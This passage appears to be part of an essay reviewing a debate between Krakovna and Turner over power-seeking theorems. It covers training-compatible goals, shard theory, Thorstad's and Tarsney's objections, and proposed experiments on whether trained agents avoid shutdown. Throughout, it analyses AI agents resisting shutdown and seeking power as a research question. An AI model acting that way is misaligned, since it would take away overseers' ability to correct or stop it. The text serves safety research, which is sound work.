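None of the listed assumptions excludes such a door, because they prevent the agent from going from new states to old ones, and the door leads from an old state to a new one. The argument works if training covered every state the agent could have reached, as in CoinRun, where no action in one level leads to a level where the coin is somewhere else. It is weaker for an agent that is trained and later used in the same connected world. In that case, every door the agent ignored is evidence that it does not value what lies behind the door, but may not be evidence that it does not value shutdown.

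### Probable and predictive definitions

The title of the paper refers to a test that Rohin Shah had proposed for definitions of an AI's "objective". A definition is *probable* if there is a good argument that the systems people build will have an objective in that sense. It is *predictive* if knowing that a system has such an objective, together with its behaviour on limited training data, lets us predict important parts of its behaviour in new situations. Shah went through several definitions and found none that was both:

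| Meaning of "objective" | Probable | Predictive |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function from training | Yes | No |
| A measure by which a search inside the network compares outcomes | No | Yes |
| Whatever the network loosely optimises for | Yes | No |
| Any function that the agent's behaviour maximises in all situations | Yes | No |
| A simple function that its behaviour maximises in all situations | No | Yes |
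| A function that its behaviour maximises on the training data | Yes | No |

The fourth definition does not help predict behaviour because one can always construct such a function from the policy itself. The last definition is the training-compatible goal. Many goals fit the training data but lead to different behaviour elsewhere, so knowing that an agent has one of them does not reveal what it will do next. Krakovna and Kramar tried to solve this by predicting a tendency that most of the goals share. If three quarters of the goals would lead the mouse to stay on, an observer can predict that it will probably stay on without knowing which square it wants.

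### Disagreements about words

Turner initially objected that the results were not predictive. Krakovna pointed out that they were, given the assumptions. Turner agreed that he had mixed up Shah's terms "predictive" and "probable". His real objection was that the assumptions were improbable.

He also disliked the phrase "goal set" for a set of reward functions. He preferred to call the one used in training a "reinforcement function", so that nobody would mistake it for what the agent wants. Krakovna answered that she was not discussing the training reward and could just as well have written "utility function", so they disagreed here only about wording.

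A longer misunderstanding concerned the first step, which described a goal as a set of internal representations of favoured and disfavoured outcomes. Turner doubted that networks contain a reward function that they maximise, and noted that the CoinRun policy and its critic had learned different things. Daniel, a commenter, replied that the theorem requires only that the agent act consistently with some value function, whether or not anything inside the network represents reward, and whatever the component labelled "critic" computes. He compared this to momentum, which is conserved even if the objects are labelled with the wrong values. Krakovna agreed, and reworded the assumption to require only some implicit representation of desired features.

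If Daniel is right that acting consistently with some reward function is enough, the first step holds, but it holds for nearly any agent, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal. The prediction about shutdown then depends almost entirely on the second step, the random draw. Turner accepted that one can describe the mouse's behaviour as maximising some function after seeing it, but he objected to using that description to predict behaviour in advance.

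The explicit assumptions did quickly settle one question, whether the result applied to language models. Turner thought it did, though Krakovna had not intended it to. Turner could find no assumption that excluded them until someone pointed out that fine-tuning by reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With the penalty, the best policy is no longer the one that is best for the reward alone, so the theorem does not cover it. This does not exclude training runs without the penalty.

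### The maze as evidence against a random goal

Turner's main objection was about evidence. A training-compatible goal can assign any reward in mazes the mouse has never seen. For example, it might reward cheese in every training maze and the bottom-left square in all others. Most goals in the set would lead the mouse neither to the cheese nor to the top right, so a goal drawn at random is unlikely to predict the mouse's attraction to both. Before seeing any results, Turner had predicted that the mouse would tend to go to the top-right block, where the cheese had always been, and look for cheese more strongly once there.

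The mismatch is worse when the theorem is applied to a new maze. Reaching the cheese ends the episode, so the square with the cheese is a final state that the mouse can visit only once, like shutdown. If 50 other squares are close enough to count, stepping onto the cheese is optimal for at most one goal in 51. Yet the mouse usually got the cheese when it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. So at least one of the theorem's assumptions fails for this network. The goal may not be a random draw, or the mouse may not know that cheese ends the episode, in which case it is not acting optimally.

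Krakovna accepted that the training-compatible set does not predict how a network generalises, but maintained that it can still predict power-seeking. Both predictions come from the same random draw. If the draw poorly predicts whether the mouse will end an episode by taking cheese, the claim that it predicts whether an agent will allow itself to be shut down needs separate support.

### Whether to formalise early

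Turner answered the complaint that his own hypothesis was informal by saying he would rather be informal and right than formal and wrong. Krakovna replied that informality makes it hard to tell whether he is right. He had said that a policy develops motivations related to obvious correlates of its past rewards. She thought these "motivations" might be training-compatible goals in a broader sense, in which case their views would not conflict. Neither of them could show otherwise without a definition. She also thought it a bad sign that the clearest summary of shard theory came from Chan, who was outside Turner's team.

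The gap in the third step supports Krakovna's position, because anyone can add a door to the example and see which assumption is missing. Readers can't check "motivations related to obvious correlates" in this way.

Turner's defence was that a prediction can be graded even if the intuitions behind it cannot. His prediction about the top-right block was specific enough to be proved wrong, and it was broadly right. But its success is better evidence for Turner's judgement than for shard theory, because the prediction doesn't follow from the theory's definitions. Another researcher could have used the same definitions to predict that the mouse would always go to the corner.

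His case against formalising too soon came from experience. He had spent thousands of hours on theorems about optimal policies and regretted each one, and he sometimes fantasised about retracting the papers. He thought the proofs were correct but described policies that training does not produce, and that calling reward functions "goals" made readers worse at reasoning about real systems. He had also dismissed a colleague who warned him early on that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study. When a definition is precise, researchers can keep proving theorems about it for years, even if it defines the wrong thing.

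Krakovna wanted clearer definitions and claims, but said she was not asking for hundreds of hours of proofs. Turner agreed that shard theory needed more precision and said this was why he had started the maze project. They still disagreed about the order of work. Krakovna wanted definitions that would make the claims checkable, while Turner wanted to look inside networks first and base the definitions on what he found.

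### Several goals instead of one

Krakovna guessed that shard theory would not affect her conclusion. She thought that assuming a randomly chosen goal already covered an agent that learns several training-compatible goals and pursues different ones in different situations. If shards included goals for which the training behaviour was not optimal, the set of possible goals would be larger, but the proof would still work as long as rearranging a goal's rewards for new states always gave another goal in the set. Turner replied that the results did not cover shards. He still expected agents with shards to seek power, but he thought the paper gave no valid argument for this.

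In the context-weighted subagent model, each of them is right under certain conditions. Suppose that, from the new situation onwards, the units have constant weights and meet the other conditions for adding up to a single utility function. Swapping the values that every unit assigns to shutdown and to X also swaps the totals, so the theorem applies to the sum under the same assumptions as before, and Krakovna's guess is correct for such agents.

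The argument needs more support if the weights change. Suppose the three squares lie beyond a hallway. One unit controls the mouse at the junction, and another that prefers Z takes over in the hallway. After the swap with X, the first unit values X at 20, shutdown at 1 and Z at 0. If the first unit correctly predicts that the mouse will end up on Z, it chooses shutdown, so the swap no longer reverses the choice. If it wrongly expects to stay in control, it chooses to stay on, and the theorem covers the decision. A proof for shards must therefore specify what each unit expects the others to do.

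The context may also determine which unit is in control when someone asks the agent to shut down. If training often rewarded the agent for stopping on request, the request may activate a unit that favours stopping. The goal in control would then be much more likely to favour shutdown than a goal drawn at random.

The proof also assumes that no reward is negative, but some units may consist of things to avoid. The assumption is there because an agent that dislikes every available state does better to experience one of them once than forever. In the original example with three squares, letting the random rewards range from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1 raises the chance that shutdown is best from 1 in 4,000 to about 13%, though this chance shrinks as the number of squares grows.

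The most serious conflict concerns the reward swaps. If shards are mostly about concepts, as in Chan's summary, a juice unit should assign value to a new room with juice in it. Swapping that room's reward with an empty room's produces a goal that the training data permit but that shard theorists would consider extremely unlikely. Extending the theorem to shards would require assuming that a unit's values for new states do not depend on how those states resemble old ones, whereas shard theory assumes that they do.

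Turner's other reason for denying that the theorem covered shards was that realistic agents need not maximise a discounted sum of anything. *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power* (2022), his earlier paper with Tadepalli, partly answers this by showing that power-seeking tendencies do not require optimal behaviour. The decision procedure only has to be *retargetable*, which roughly means that changes to its parameters, such as swapped rewards, redirect its choices. A collection of shards could have this property. But the result still concerns most parameter settings, so applying it to a particular agent requires an argument that training produces a typical setting.

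Krakovna said she had only a vague intuition that power would be useful for most contextual goals, and did not see how to make it precise. She and Turner shared this expectation about shard-based agents, but neither had a proof of it.

### Thorstad's criticism of the theorems

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised power-seeking theorems by asking what they would establish if their assumptions held. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) includes Krakovna and Kramar's theorem among those that "shift the premise". The argument that AI might cause a catastrophe requires agents to pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently, but a theorem about shutdown shows only that agents avoid being turned off. For example, a mouse that stays on in order to sit on square X has no evident aim of gaining power over people.

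He also points out that agents with several goals do not pursue one of them regardless of the others. Money would help him achieve many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. In the context-weighted model, an agent may not seek power even when power is useful to every unit, because some units may count heavily against the means of getting it. Krakovna's intuition about contextual goals is therefore weaker than it first appears.

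Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the counting of states itself. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Suppose the mouse can choose between Dreamland, with nine states, and the three squares. If each of the twelve is equally likely to be its favourite, it enters Dreamland 75% of the time. Either designers can make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer, which implies that the number of states is a poor guide to what agents do. An agent whose units are about concepts would also value similar states similarly, so the Dreamland example and the problem with swapping juice for an empty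 room have the same source.

Thorstad also objects that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its values. He would help an old lady across the street rather than rob her. Most rearrangements of the values he assigns to helping, robbing, blackmailing and murdering her would favour a crime, and adding more possible crimes would increase that proportion without making him more likely to commit one. To connect the proportion with behaviour, a theorist has to show that the agent could easily have ended up with the rearranged values.

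Thorstad aims this objection mainly at the 2021 theorem, which did not model training. The training-compatible set partly answers the objection by excluding goals that training would have ruled out. But it lets training constrain only the states the agent visited, so the objection still applies in full to new situations. Thorstad assumes the opposite, that capable agents with decent training will learn to care about the right things in new situations too. He supports this partly by citing the sensible moral judgements of language models, but a model's answers about what it would do are limited evidence of what motivates it.

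Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the claim without counting states. An agent that survives can usually bring about whatever would have happened without it, simply by doing nothing. Survival therefore offers at least as many possibilities as destruction, and usually more, so an agent that maximises expected utility has some reason to prefer it. Making Dreamland larger does not affect this argument. The argument does assume that the agent cares only about outcomes. Tarsney leaves open what happens if agents also have preferences about their own actions, such as an aversion to seeking power. Honesty-like shards of the kind Grietzer described could include such preferences.

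Tarsney also proved that two options cannot always be ranked by power when the agent's goals are unknown. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that finds only one outcome bad does better with the first option, while an agent that finds only one outcome good does better with the second. Predicting which option a trained agent will choose therefore requires knowing which kind of agent training tends to produce. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI agents are close to random.

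### What evidence could settle

Once Krakovna and Kramar had stated the random draw as an assumption, researchers could test it. They could train many copies of an agent on the same levels, starting from different random weights, and place each copy at a junction like the mouse's. If goals for new states are random, at most a quarter of the copies should shut down when there are three squares, and at most one in 31 when there are 30. If a tenth of them shut down whatever the number of squares, the counting argument is wrong for these agents. Researchers could then make the shutdown state look more or less like something that training had rewarded. If that greatly changed the share of copies that shut down, it would favour Turner's view that past reinforcement shapes what agents do in new situations.

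Such a test would not show what the most capable systems do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the 2023 theorem assumes training-compatibility instead of optimality, which is still an idealisation. It also acknowledges that whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as undesirable is an open empirical question. An agent may avoid shutdown for many reasons, so answering that question would take the kind of evidence that identified the cheese channels.

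Experiments would also not determine which model a researcher should want, because that depends on what the model is for. Krakovna wanted a conclusion that holds across many possible agents, including ones that nobody has built or examined. A crude assumption about goals can be reasonable for that purpose if the conclusion still holds under a weaker assumption. Turner wanted to predict what particular networks do. A model that gives almost no probability to the mouse's behaviour is bad for that purpose, even if every theorem about it is correct.

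Shah preferred not to say that an AI "has an objective". He suggested stating what the AI did in training, what it will do in some new situation, and the reason for expecting this. A commenter objected that the same advice would stop us from talking about human goals, which helps us predict people. Shah replied that we can rely on long experience and introspection for people but have neither for AI systems, although experience with them will accumulate.
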